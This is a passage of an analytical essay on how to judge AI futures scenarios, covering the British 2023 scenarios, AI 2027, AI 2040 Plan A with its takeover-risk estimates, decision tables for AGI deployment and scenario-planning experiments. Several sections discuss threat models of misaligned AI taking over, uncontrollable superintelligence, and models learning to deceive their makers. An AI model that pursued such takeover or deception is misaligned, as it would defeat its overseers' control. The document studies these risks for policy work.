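The British scenarios of 2023, to which more than 70 experts contributed, describe 2030 and have no probabilities, so nobody can judge yet whether they were right. But the Government Office for Science could check whether they focused on the right uncertainties. For the 2026 update, it decided that its five critical uncertainties still captured the main ones, but it rewrote all the evidence behind them.

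In the meantime, the length of software tasks that leading models could complete had grown from around 4 minutes in March 2024 to the 12 hours measured in February 2026. The largest technology firms had more than doubled their capital spending between 2023 and 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released a system that cost far less to train than Western ones, and the US government had shifted its priority from safety to growth.

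All of these developments fit under headings the team chose in 2023, such as capability, ownership and international cooperation. The team deserves credit for that, although headings this broad would have fitted almost any three years of AI news. The need to separate job losses from adoption is more revealing, because the first set had combined two factors that can change independently.

### What a hit or a miss can show

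Kokotajlo told Collier that the 2021 story was his best guess at a plausible course of events, not a claim that everything in it would happen. A few wrong details therefore don't make it a failure, but it would also be unfair to count every accurate detail as a success while excusing every mistake on the grounds that the story was never a prediction.

For a single best-guess story, the fairest way to use the record is the method the AI Futures Project recommends. The author writes down a detailed course of events, waits, checks whether events are broadly following it, and then adjusts the dates. This works as long as the world differs from the story mainly in speed. If events take a different direction, as they did with propaganda, there is no meaningful pace to calculate.

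A set of contrasting scenarios needs a different test. Most of the scenarios are bound not to happen, so those misses mean little. The important failure is leaving people unprepared for a major event that none of the scenarios covered. A catastrophic scenario may also fail to come true because people heeded its warning, as Wood hoped for his. To claim this as a success, its author would have to show that someone acted on the warning.

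A good record should make readers take an author more seriously, but only somewhat. Suppose a reader gives Kokotajlo a 10 percent chance of having exceptional insight into AI, and thinks someone with such insight is twice as likely as someone without it to produce a record like the 2021 story's. The record should then raise the reader's estimate to about 18 percent. Kokotajlo, when asked how far the 2021 story should change people's minds, said "certainly not zero, but not infinite either".

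He also pointed out that *AI 2027* is harder to get right in one respect, because it covers more technological changes than the 2021 story. That story went from chatbots to agents, while *AI 2027* goes on to AI that keeps learning after its release, entirely new designs and an intelligence explosion. Success in predicting the earlier changes is only indirect evidence about predictions of the later ones. The two endings of *AI 2027* also share the same history until they divide, so every accurate prediction about 2025 and 2026 equally supports the ending in which people survive and the one in which AI replaces them.

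## Utility: does it help anyone decide?

A scenario is useful if it helps someone make a better decision. It might change how they rank their options or reveal an option nobody had considered. It might also supply a trigger, which is an observable event, agreed in advance, that prompts a review or a change of policy.

The story of the levy on computing power could help a finance ministry in all of these ways. Once officials see how easily the largest AI users could move abroad, they may prefer a tax that doesn't depend on where the data centres are. They may negotiate a common rate with neighbouring countries before introducing the levy. They could also agree to review the rate as soon as any of the ten largest AI users applies to build a data centre abroad. But if the ministry would have made the same decisions without the story, the story was useless, even if every detail later came true.

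### Vivid, popular or persuasive

A scenario can be vivid, famous or popular without improving anyone's decisions, though people easily mistake these qualities for utility. According to *The methodological limits of the AI 2027 forecast*, Gary Marcus called *AI 2027* "undeniably vivid" and compared it to a thriller, but rejected it as a forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) points out that the scenario also won its writers worldwide fame. The Government Office for Science reports that its British scenarios are "in regular demand" across government. That shows officials like working with the scenarios, but the officials could still carry on as planned afterwards.

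Persuasion is harder to separate from utility because it also changes decisions. If a frightening story leads a minister to ban a line of research, the minister has ranked the options differently, but not necessarily better. One check is to ask which step in the story changed the minister's mind, and whether the minister would reverse the decision if that step turned out to be false.

### A worked example

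Suppose a government has to decide what to do about a newly built AGI. It can let the developer deploy it everywhere now, require deployment in stages with tests between them, or delay deployment for several years. Officials score how each option would turn out in three scenarios. The numbers are invented:

| Option | Optimistic | Pragmatic | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 100 | 60 | −500 |
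| Staged deployment | 80 | 50 | −100 |
| Delay | 40 | 20 | −50 |

Staging gives up some of the benefits but greatly limits the damage in a catastrophe, because fewer hospitals, banks and power stations depend on the AGI when it fails.

Let the optimistic scenario have a probability of 0.3 and the catastrophic one a probability of p, which leaves 0.7 − p for the pragmatic one. The expected value of an option is its average score, weighted by these probabilities:

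| Option | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 0.3 × 100 + (0.7 − p) × 60 − 500p | 72 − 560p |
| Staged deployment | 0.3 × 80 + (0.7 − p) × 50 − 100p | 59 − 150p |
| Delay | 0.3 × 40 + (0.7 − p) × 20 − 50p | 26 − 70p |

If p is the probability of catastrophe, deploying now and staging are equally good when 72 − 560p = 59 − 150p, so 410p = 13 and p is about 3.2 percent. Staging and delay are equally good when 59 − 150p = 26 − 70p, so 80p = 33 and p is about 41 percent. Deploying now is therefore best when p is below about 3.2 percent, staging is best from there to about 41 percent, and delay is best above that.

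To choose an option, the government only needs to know which side of a threshold p lies on. Experts who put p at 5 and 35 percent disagree by a factor of seven, but both should recommend staging. Experts who put it at 2 and 5 percent are much closer together, yet they should recommend different options. The government doesn't need a precise probability for the optimistic scenario either. Changing it from 0.3 to 0.1 or 0.5 would only move the lower threshold to 2.7 or 3.7 percent.

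The thresholds depend much more on the scores. If officials rated a catastrophe after immediate deployment at −5,000 instead of −500, deploying now would be best only if p were below about 0.26 percent. People who argue about the probability of catastrophe may therefore be disagreeing about how bad it would be, which they can check by comparing their tables.

### Choosing without probabilities

A government that doesn't trust any estimate of p can still use the scores. If it judges each option by its worst case, it will choose delay, because −50 is better than −100 or −500.

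It can also try to minimise regret, which is the difference between an option's score and the best score available in the same scenario:

| Option | Optimistic | Pragmatic | Catastrophic | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 0 | 0 | 450 | 450 |
| Staged deployment | 20 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| Delay | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60 |

By this rule the government chooses staging, though only narrowly.

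Judging by the worst case means ignoring what happens in the other two scenarios. The government would choose delay even if the probability of catastrophe were one in a million, giving up more than half of the benefits of AGI to avoid it. Minimising regret counts missed benefits as well as disasters, so it may suit officials who will have to answer for both. But neither rule removes the disagreement about p, because someone still has to decide which catastrophes are credible enough to include in the table.

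### Plausible, consequential and demanding

Sarma and colleagues at RAND recommend planning for scenarios that are plausible, consequential and demanding, especially those nobody has properly prepared for. A scenario is demanding if existing plans and institutions could not cope with it. They argue that planning for difficult scenarios often produces tools that also help in easier ones, and that planners tend to concentrate on comfortable futures that seem likely.

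Some policy tools are useful in more scenarios than others. A government team that can test whether an AI would help someone design a dangerous pathogen is useful in all three scenarios. A law that lets ministers shut down every large data centre within an hour is useful mainly in the catastrophic one, and someone could abuse it in the other two.

RAND's approach also has drawbacks. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that badly designed rules can favour large companies over small ones, hold back defensive uses of AI and discourage research without anyone ever knowing what was lost. They add that people could justify almost any precaution by pointing to an unlikely catastrophe. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) worry that extreme optimism and pessimism are undermining effective AI governance.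 They also take long-term risks seriously, so the dispute is partly about how much attention the extremes should get.

Sarma and colleagues recommend starting with measures that would be worthwhile in many futures, such as technical expertise in government and independent testing of AI. A company can do the same. Convergence Analysis, a research group, describes how Anthropic considered optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios for how difficult it is to make AI safe. One of Anthropic's goals was to find better ways of measuring how safe a system is. It could invest in this without knowing which scenario it was in, because the measurements would show that AI is safe in the optimistic scenario and help convince other people that it isn't in the pessimistic one.

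Convergence Analysis points out that an ideal strategy would work in every scenario, but few do, so people have to judge which scenarios are more likely. They also need to consider uncertain factors together. For example, a government might normally prefer AGI in twenty years to AGI in five, because that leaves more time for safety research. If making AI safe were easy, it might prefer five years, to get the benefits sooner.

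### What a trigger can do

Sarma and colleagues' examples of triggers are AI completing multi-week software projects without human help and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either event would require planners to revise any scenario in which AGI is still far away.

Both need a more exact definition. The 500,000-line program that AI translated in under two weeks would have taken a person far longer, but it is unclear whether translating an existing program should count as a software project, or how much people helped. The automation of AI research is even harder for a government to measure, because the companies that do the research hold the best data. Without that data, officials may not be able to tell whether the trigger has happened, and so couldn't use it to decide when to act.

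The worked example shows what a good trigger adds. Suppose the government puts p at 10 percent, so staging is the best option. Before deciding, it can run a safety test that raises an alarm 80 percent of the time if the catastrophic scenario is true, and 10 percent of the time if either of the others is. The overall chance of an alarm is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17. An alarm would raise p to 0.08/0.17, or about 47 percent, so the government should delay. Without an alarm, p would fall to 0.02/0.83, or about 2.4 percent, so the government should deploy now.

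The test raises the government's expected score from 44 to about 48. The gain is modest because the test misses a fifth of catastrophes. A weaker test that left p between 3.2 and 41 percent whatever the result would add nothing, because the government would choose staging either way.

Different policies need different triggers. Sarma and colleagues argue that security measures should respond to what AI can do in tests, even before its release, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists. Help for workers can respond to actual job losses. But a government can't build a benefits system in a month, so it has to do much of the work before the losses appear.

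They also warn against treating these indicators as "trip wires" that automatically set off a response. AI has passed professional examinations and other milestones without any dramatic change in policy, partly because people disputed what each milestone meant. A trigger that only starts a review avoids this problem, but officials can ignore the review unless they have agreed beforehand who will conduct it and by when.

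Automatic triggers seem better suited to economic measures, because jobs are easier to count than dangerous capabilities. *A Plan for Economic Security in an AI Future* (Mills, 2025) proposes an index of job disruption that would trigger a tax on corporate equity. Legislators could pass the law now, and the tax would stay dormant until the index triggered it. However, companies facing the tax would have a strong incentive to dispute the index.

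### Scenario scrutiny

A government can also use a scenario to test a particular policy. The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, calls this "scenario scrutiny" and describes the method in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*. A writer tries to write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better, asking at each step what happens next and whether anyone in the story is overlooking an obvious way to serve their own interests. If the writer can't find a plausible path to success, the policy probably has a serious weakness.

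The team found such a weakness in its own plan, which was for the United States and China to agree to pause AI development before either had an AI that could outperform the best human programmers. While writing the story, the team realised that neither country could easily check whether the other was keeping its promise, because much of the necessary technology did not exist. It therefore went back several steps and added an urgent programme to develop that technology, which governments could start before they reached any agreement.

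The same post applies the test to laws that make AI developers liable for harm. Suppose an American company is using an AI it doesn't fully trust to speed up its research, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. The company may lose control of the AI if it continues, but it loses its lead if it stops. The threat of a lawsuit may have prevented some risky releases earlier, but it offers little help now. Someone who worries mainly about criminals misusing AI could reply that this is the wrong scenario, because in the one they have in mind the courts still work and liability makes companies more careful. The two sides would then be arguing about which danger is more likely, which is more useful than arguing about whether liability is good in general.

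Passing scenario scrutiny is not enough to justify a policy. The AI Futures Project compares it to a building firm submitting a blueprint with its bid, which the client should require but shouldn't treat as sufficient to win the contract. A policy that works in one future may fail in most others, so it also needs a stress test, in which planners check how it would perform in each of a set of scenarios.

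### AI 2040: Plan A

In July 2026 the same team published AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, a much longer scenario that recommends a policy. Larsen, Kokotajlo and four colleagues call it "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". They don't expect governments to carry out the plan, but the scenario describes what they predict would happen if governments did.

In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. Hamamoto (2026) summarises what comes next in *What Is AI 2040?*, a guide for business executives. Owners of large data centres declare their chips, and each country sends inspectors to the other. The two countries pause all new AI training but let people keep using existing models. Development resumes in 2030 under rules that make almost all AI research public, which allows dozens of companies to catch up with the leaders. In 2035,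 when AI matches the best human experts in every field, developers stop making it more capable until they know how to make it trustworthy. They resume work towards superintelligence in 2040.

To discourage cheating, each country in the scenario builds new data centres where its rival could easily seize or destroy them, an arrangement called "mutually assured compute destruction". China puts some in Canada, and the United States puts some in Mongolia.

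They contrast the plan with other courses the United States could take. Hamamoto reports estimates from one of the plan's supplements:

| Plan | What the United States does | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI | Chance of a great future | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Agrees a verified international slowdown | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B | Sabotages China's AI projects and uses the time for safety | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
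| C+ | Slows its own companies through regulation | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C | Lets the leading company spend part of its lead on safety | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D | Races at nearly full speed | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

The outcome estimates for each plan are Eli Lifland's, and the last column gives the range among five of the authors. The table shows the version of Plan B that includes physical attacks. A further option, Plan S, is an indefinite halt. Lifland has little confidence in the exact numbers but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D.

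In these estimates, the government's choice changes the probability of a catastrophe, whereas in the worked example it changed only how bad the catastrophe would be. Greenblatt (2025), another of the six authors, had earlier estimated the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent under a plan built on strong international cooperation and 75 percent with almost no dedicated effort. Lifland's figures imply a 28 percent risk under Plan A, four times Greenblatt's lower figure, although the two plans are not identical. Both still rank international cooperation first, and a government choosing between these plans needs the ranking more than the exact risks.

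### Can a scenario justify any policy?

Séb Krier, who works at an AI company, objected that it isn't very hard to design a scenario that favours a particular outcome, and that a lot of detail can make a story seem more coherent than it is. Krier also complained that such stories mix descriptions, predictions and recommendations. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* answers that coherence is very difficult to achieve. While writing the plan, the team repeatedly had ideas that seemed good but contradicted another part of it, and had to choose between them. The team concedes that it could have separated its predictions from its recommendations better.

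The reply is only partly convincing. Coherence rules out some stories, but a skilled writer could probably produce a coherent one for each of several rival policies. In the worked example, deploying now is best in the optimistic and pragmatic scenarios and delay is best in the catastrophic one, so a writer who is free to pick the scenario can make either policy look right. Staging has the highest expected value over a wide range of probabilities, but no single story would support it because it is not the best option in any one scenario.

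A better answer to Krier's objection is to settle the options and the measures of success before anyone writes the scenarios, and then to score every option in every scenario. The options have to include those that the writers dislike. Otherwise, the writers can change the result by adding or removing an option. Suppose officials who minimise their largest regret add a permanent ban on AGI, which scores 0 in the optimistic and pragmatic scenarios and −30 in the catastrophic one. They would not choose the ban, because its largest regret is 100. But adding it improves the best available score in the catastrophic scenario from −50 to −30, which raises the largest regret of staging from 50 to 70. The largest regret of delay stays at 60, so the officials now choose delay instead of staging.

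The measure of success matters just as much. A government might deploy now if it counted only economic output, but delay if it counted only deaths. If officials pick the measure after reading the scenarios, they will be tempted to pick one that supports the policy they already favor.

Scenarios are also more useful when people with different views write them. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (Larsen, 2026) notes that nobody has publicly worked through the rival proposals in nearly as much depth as Plan A, and asks for scenarios about an indefinite halt, limits on AI chips, and a joint international project. Until those exist, anyone comparing the plans has to weigh a detailed story against short proposals. The detail may make Plan A more persuasive than it should be, but it also gives critics more to dispute.

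Critics have already found specific problems with the plan in AI 2040. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that the plan has no proper procedure for settling a dispute before one country starts destroying the other's data centres. According to Larsen, Tom Davidson objected that the plan lets the world accumulate huge amounts of computing power, which companies could quickly use in a dangerous race if the agreement collapsed. Larsen suggests a version that limits computing power instead of algorithms. The scenario thus led to a new option, so it can be useful even to people who reject its recommendation.

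Readers can also ask which recommendations depend on which assumptions. Pethokoukis (2026), in *Superintelligence soon*, finds the economic argument weak even if the technological one is right, and so doubts the policies that rest on it. In the story, the US economy grows by about 50 percent in 2032, and fees on computing power and robots fund a payment of $45,000 to every American adult, which would be impossible with ordinary growth. A member of the team, replying to comments on its answer to Krier, goes further, writing that the plan's policies make sense only if AI can greatly surpass people and AGI can cause explosive growth. That seems to concede too much, since a slowdown could still be worthwhile if AI became dangerous without making anyone much richer.

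### Useful but unlikely

The least likely scenario in a set may be the most useful. In the worked example, with p at 10 percent, the pragmatic scenario is six times as likely as the catastrophic one. But if officials dropped the pragmatic scenario and gave its probability to the optimistic one, they would still choose staging, because the lower threshold would rise only from 3.2 to 4.8 percent and the upper one from 41 to 44 percent. If they dropped the catastrophic scenario instead, they would choose to deploy now whatever the probabilities, because that is the best option in both remaining scenarios.

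A set of scenarios chosen for its usefulness can therefore misrepresent what is likely, as the Centre for Future Generations' set misrepresents how likely open models are to be misused.

If usefulness were the only criterion, people could also overturn any decision by inventing a worse catastrophe. If a catastrophe after immediate deployment is scored at −500,000, officials should reject immediate deployment even if the chance of catastrophe is only 1 in 30,000. An opponent could then describe an equally terrible result of waiting, such as a dictator building AGI first. Officials can resist this only by asking whether each story has a believable path to its ending and by scrutinizing the dangers on both sides equally.

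Plan A recommends a course it describes as unlikely. The two positions are compatible, but someone deciding whether to campaign for the plan needs to estimate how much the campaign would change. On Lifland's figures, moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A would raise the chance of avoiding a takeover by 0.01 × (72 − 25), or 0.47 points. If the same effort could move three points from Plan D to Plan C+, the gain would be 0.03 × (45 − 25), or 0.6 points. A campaigner could therefore agree that Plan A is the best plan and still do more good by working for domestic regulation.

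A plan that nobody could carry out would be much less useful, however good its ending. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* says Plan A reads a bit like a fairy tale in which leaders suddenly set aside politics and greed. The AI Futures Project calls the plan "plausible enough to aim for" in its launch announcement.

 

The 3 to 15 percent estimate depends on both whether an American president would propose the deal and whether China would accept it and keep to it. A president deciding whether to propose the deal should ignore the first question, because the decision itself will settle it. The more useful estimate for that decision is the chance that China would accept the deal and keep to it if the United States made a serious offer.

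## Whether scenario exercises have changed decisions about AI

A scenario that could improve a decision may still have no effect on one. If a finance minister quotes the story of the levy on computing power in a speech, the story has attracted attention. The minister may also claim that it persuaded the government to drop the levy, and may sincerely believe this but be mistaken. To show that the story changed the decision, someone would need a record of what the ministry planned beforehand and a reason to think it would have kept to that plan without the story.

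Experiments can provide this kind of comparison, and researchers have run several on scenario planning in business and transport. The evidence about AI scenarios is weaker and consists mostly of reports of who used them and what participants recommended.

### Experiments with students

Two early experiments tested whether scenarios make people more confident and reached opposite results. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) describes both. In 1993 Paul Schoemaker had MBA students forecast figures such as market share and give a range around each forecast. After using scenarios, the students widened their ranges, which suggests they had become less sure. In 1996 Kuhn and Sniezek had psychology undergraduates make forecasts five decades ahead, for example of the world's population and Chicago's murder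 rate. Those who used scenarios were more confident than a control group. Schoemaker had no control group, and the MBA students knew their subject better, so either difference might explain the conflict.

Researchers later ran experiments on choices. Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, tested 252 graduate management students. Scenario planning reduced the framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts appear as a loss instead of a gain. It also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did, though Phadnis and colleagues note that the students rated the quality of their own decisions.

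*Overcoming strategic persistence* (Healey and Hodgkinson, 2024) reports the most direct test of whether scenario exercises change decisions. Participants played many rounds of a business simulation in which a successful strategy eventually stopped working. Players who had imagined several futures for their industry were more likely to believe in a new strategy, and therefore more likely to switch to the winning one. The exercise helped less when a player had been very successful with the old strategy. If governments behave like these players, scenarios will have the least effect on a government whose approach to AI has worked well so far, even if AGI is about to make that approach obsolete.

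Researchers know a simulation's winning strategy in advance, but nobody knows the winning strategy for AGI. Such an experiment can therefore show that scenarios make people more willing to switch strategies, but not that they will switch to a better one when the decision is about AGI.

### Experts judging real projects

Phadnis and colleagues studied experts instead of students. They ran three workshops for American transport agencies that wanted advice on investments for the next 30 years. The participants included company executives and government planners, and the agencies told them their opinions would be used in real plans.

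In the first two workshops, each expert filled in a questionnaire a few days beforehand, saying whether the agency should make each investment and how sure they were. The researchers then assigned the experts at random to one of several scenarios, balancing the groups by type of employer. Each group spent the morning on its scenario. The experts watched a video about it, discussed what the region would need, divided 100 points among the investments, and vetoed one to three that would be wasteful in that future. They then answered the questionnaire again. After lunch, the groups presented their results to each other, and the experts answered it a third time.

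Many judgements changed, but average confidence stayed about the same. At an ocean port, 198 of 285 judgements were different at the end of the day, while average confidence went from 81.1 to 81.4 percent. Experts who were certain beforehand were about half as likely as the average expert to change a judgement after the morning session.

The direction of the changes depended on the scenario. When experts at the port changed their judgement of an investment that their group had found useful in their scenario, 63 percent of the changes were in its favour, compared with 47 percent for all investments. When the group had found an investment wasteful, 69 percent of the changes went against it, compared with 53 percent overall. The finding is partly circular, because the same experts cast the votes that defined "useful" and "wasteful". It is still slightly alarming, because the questionnaire asked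 what the agency should do in the real world, and the experts moved towards whatever suited a future the researchers had assigned them at random.

The third workshop, at a federal agency, tested whether scenarios make people prefer flexible plans. Twenty-seven experts recommended the least flexible option, committing money to specific projects, in 65 percent of cases before the workshop and 50 percent after seeing all the scenarios. Support for one of the more flexible options rose from 12 to 23 percent.

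None of the three workshops had a control group, because the agencies needed everyone's advice. Some experts might have changed their answers after any day of discussion with knowledgeable colleagues, or because they were answering the same question twice. The experts were also not accountable for their recommendations, and the study followed their judgements only until the end of the day. The study is good evidence that scenarios can change professional advice, but it doesn't show that they changed any port an agency built.

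For a government with an AGI to deploy, the flexible option would be something like deployment in stages. These results suggest that officials would be somewhat more likely to recommend staged deployment after spending a day on several contrasting scenarios. If they worked through only the catastrophic scenario, they might favour the option that works best in a catastrophe.

### Success stories and box-ticking

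Companies sometimes credit a decision to a scenario. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* gives two cases. In 2001 the delivery company UPS bought Mail Boxes Etc., a chain with more than 3,500 shops, after managers considered a scenario of a deregulated, global market. A credit union whose only corporate sponsor was the energy company Enron had used scenarios in which it could not rely on Enron for growth. It reduced its dependence on Enron, and so survived when Enron collapsed.

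These are real decisions, and the credit union's is impressive. But *Towards a (Pragmatic) Science of Strategic Intervention* calls such success stories "extremely weak from a scientific standpoint", because they reveal nothing about the method's limits. Companies have little reason to publicise bad decisions they made because of a scenario, such as buying the wrong chain of shops.

It is also a mistake to conclude too early that an exercise failed. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study of NASA's Johnson Space Center, which trains astronauts and runs crewed missions. In 2005 a new director asked for a twenty-year strategy, and a team from outside the leadership wrote three scenarios. In one of them the centre became an "integrator" that linked NASA with private companies and foreign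 partners. The centre's leaders thought private human spaceflight was unrealistic. At a retreat in 2006 they rejected the scenarios and wrote their own, in which the centre stayed dominant. Yet the idea of an integrator caught on, and the centre later formed alliances with industry and appointed a chief technologist.

One of the study's authors had worked at NASA for more than three decades, which gave the study unusual access but made it less independent. Private spaceflight also grew rapidly in those years, so the leaders may have changed course because of that growth rather than the scenarios. Still, an evaluation at the end of 2006 would have missed whatever influence the exercise had.

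Making scenarios compulsory does not guarantee that anyone uses them. Chermack and colleagues describe an analysis of climate scenarios in the public reports of 24 large Australian companies. Many of the companies treated the requirement as "box-ticking", and only some showed a concrete change in investment, business model or risk management. A law requiring AI developers to publish scenarios could easily have the same result unless it also required them to name the decisions the scenarios had affected.

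Schoemaker and Phadnis write in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick* (2025) that even willing organisations often struggle with this last step. Sarma and colleagues similarly observe that governments rarely use forecasts in planning unless senior officials direct people to do so.

### How British departments have used the 2023 scenarios

Britain has the best-documented official set of AI scenarios. The Government Office for Science wrote the first version quickly to inform the international AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023. The office recommended three uses for the scenarios: choosing a desirable future and working back from it, testing policies in each scenario, and checking whether plans could survive unexpected shocks.

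The Government Office for Science reports in its 2026 update that its own scenarios "have been used widely across government", but it doesn't identify a policy that they changed. The health department's adaptation of the new set is a more specific example, since officials had to decide which scenarios mattered for health, but this step still comes before a policy decision. Better evidence would be a draft policy from before a stress test, the weakness that the test exposed, and the revised policy.

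The scenarios may well have changed policies without leaving this kind of record. Officials don't usually note which workshop led them to drop an idea, and a policy that a department abandons early may never become public. The reported use is therefore consistent with either a large influence or almost none.

The Office also wants the updated scenarios to serve as what its foreword calls a "shared baseline" for thinking about AI across government. A common set would stop the finance and health departments from planning for incompatible futures, but any gap in the set would affect every department. The update has no scenario in which AI far surpasses people and still obeys its operators, so a government that relied on it alone might have no plan for that future.

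The research company Thinks also carried out a public engagement exercise to accompany the first set. The Office wanted to know how plausible people found the scenarios, which parts they felt strongly about, and what might lead to a better future. Participants agreed that safety mattered more than how capable AI becomes. They thought government and regulators were responsible for making AI safe and protecting jobs, and they expected organisations that use AI to follow the rules and behave ethically.

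Participants also found the risks easier to imagine than the opportunities, probably in part because the Office had deliberately left out largely benign futures. People who have just read about five difficult futures are likely to ask for safety. The Office acknowledges that the exercise was smaller and faster than it would have liked, and the experts it consulted wanted a much larger public dialogue before anyone designs AI regulation. The results help show how people react to these five scenarios, but they are weak evidence of what the public wants from AI in general.

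### The Canadian workshop of March 2025

On 26 March 2025, about 30 people, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the AI industry, met in Ottawa for a one-day workshop on AI and national security scenarios. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank, hosted it with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, of the think tank, report on the workshop in *AI National Security Scenarios*.

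The organisers built the scenarios from three uncertain factors: how fast AI improves, how reliably people can control it, and how many developers are at the frontier. They chose five futures for 2030 that would draw attention to neglected risks:

| Scenario | State of AI in 2030 | Main danger | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | About as capable as in 2025, but easier to control | Misuse | Encourage adoption and strengthen cyber defences |
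| Precarious Precipice | Advanced, but short of AGI | People gradually lose influence | Manage the disruption and coordinate regulation |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more controllable superintelligences | War at machine speed | Cooperate to reduce the risk of conflict |
| Hyperpower | One controllable superintelligence | Global tyranny | Cooperate so that it serves everyone |
| Rogue ASI | One or more uncontrollable superintelligences | Human extinction | Cooperate to prevent anyone from building it |

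Hyperpower and Hypercompetition cover the future that is missing from the British update. This matters in practice because research on control would help to prevent Rogue ASI but not Hyperpower. In Hyperpower the AI already does what its owner wants, so protection has to come from limits on the owner.

The main recommendation was for governments to start preparing for AGI or superintelligence within five years. Participants also suggested limits on AI in areas such as nuclear launch decisions, arms-control agreements between the leading AI powers, and safeguards against one chief executive or political leader taking control of powerful AI. The most demanding proposal was to prevent anyone from developing AGI or superintelligence until the risk had been judged tolerable through a legitimate process.

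A government office helped to organise the workshop and its officials took part, so the scenarios reached people who could use them. But the workshop's recommendations don't by themselves show that any decision changed, and Cass-Beggs and da Mota state that their report does not necessarily reflect the views of all participants. The think tank had set up its Global AI Risks Initiative to promote international governance of AI before the workshop, so its conclusion that countries need to cooperate is not surprising. A reader can't tell how many participants already believed this when they arrived. A questionnaire before and after, like the one in the American transport workshops, would have shown this with little extra work.

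### AI 2027 and a scenario that moved share prices

*AI 2027* probably attracted more attention than any government scenario, including from people close to policy. Cass-Beggs and da Mota cite it first in their list of AI scenario studies. Sarma and colleagues also cite it, and thank its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, for comments on their own study. Policy researchers therefore knew the story, but these citations are not evidence that it changed anyone's advice. The published story cannot have influenced the discussion at the Ottawa workshop, because it came out eight days later, on 3 April 2025.

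In a May 2025 interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat, Vice President JD Vance said he had read *AI 2027*. When Douthat asked whether the United States could pause AI development if things went wrong, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. He did not say the scenario had influenced him, and his worry about China was common in Washington long before it appeared. For an AI company, evidence of a changed decision would be a training or release plan that managers altered after discussing the scenario.

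Financial markets react faster and leave a better record. In February 2026 the investment newsletter Citrini Research published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", a fictional memo dated June 2028 in which AI replaces large numbers of office workers, unemployment passes 10 percent and share prices collapse. On the next trading day, shares in several companies it named, including DoorDash and American Express, fell sharply.

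Selling a share is a decision, so the price fall suggests the memo did more than attract attention. But investors were also worried that day about new American tariffs, so it's hard to say how much of the fall the memo caused. Some sellers may not have believed the story and sold only because they expected other readers to sell. The fall therefore doesn't show that the memo improved anyone's judgement of what AI will do by 2028.

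### Scenarios that change what they describe

People who act on a scenario can make it more or less likely to come true. Sarma and colleagues, writing about forecasts, call this effect "reflexivity". Optimistic forecasts of AGI attract money and talent, which may bring AGI sooner. Pessimistic ones may reduce investment or make people complacent, which may delay it.

Their main example is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at regular intervals. It started as a description of the past. The semiconductor industry then based its shared plans on it, and every firm knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep pace. Gordon Moore, who had made the observation, called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". This helped suppliers, chipmakers and investors plan for the same date. A widely accepted date for AGI could help safety researchers and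 regulators in the same way. However, forecasters and people at AI companies often belong to the same social circles, so they could all plan for the same wrong date.

A scenario about a race can be dangerous because it can help cause one. Suppose two governments would each prefer a slow and careful approach, but each will race if it thinks the other is more likely than not to race. At first, both put that chance at 40 percent, so neither races. Then officials in both countries read a vivid scenario about a race and raise their estimates to 60 percent. Both now race, and the scenario comes true although neither government wanted it to. A scenario in which the two countries reach a deal could have the opposite effect, which is one argument for publishing such scenarios even when a deal is unlikely.

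Something similar may have happened with nuclear weapons. *The Rise of the Futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020), a Brookings Institution paper, cites the finding that 90 percent of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 began with a surprise attack on the United States, although such an attack was very unlikely. Planning for a surprise attack encouraged the military to keep missiles ready to launch at short notice, which made an accidental launch more likely.

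Warnings can also prevent what they describe, as Wood hopes *Dateline* will, but this is hard to prove. In the late 1990s, experts warned that computers would fail on 1 January 2000 because many programs stored only the last two digits of the year. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong. Engineers who had found and fixed serious faults could reasonably claim success. But countries that had spent much less also had few problems, so some of the spending was probably unnecessary. Anyone who claims that a scenario averted an AI catastrophe will face the same dispute, and will have a stronger case if they can point to a specific fault that somebody fixed.

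Stories about AI could also influence AI systems themselves, because language models learn from text that includes such stories. A model trained on many accounts of machines that deceive their makers might become more likely to behave that way. The AI Futures Project rejected this concern in a 2025 post titled "We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy". Developers can test whether the effect occurs by training one model with such stories and another without them, then comparing how the two behave.

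### Should governments wait for observed outcomes?

Some critics think stories about the future already have too much influence on AI policy. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three texts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) warns that superintelligence will probably destroy humanity. The investor Marc Andreessen promises abundance if governments leave technology alone. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) argues that AI will deepen existing injustice unless the communities it affects have a say in it.

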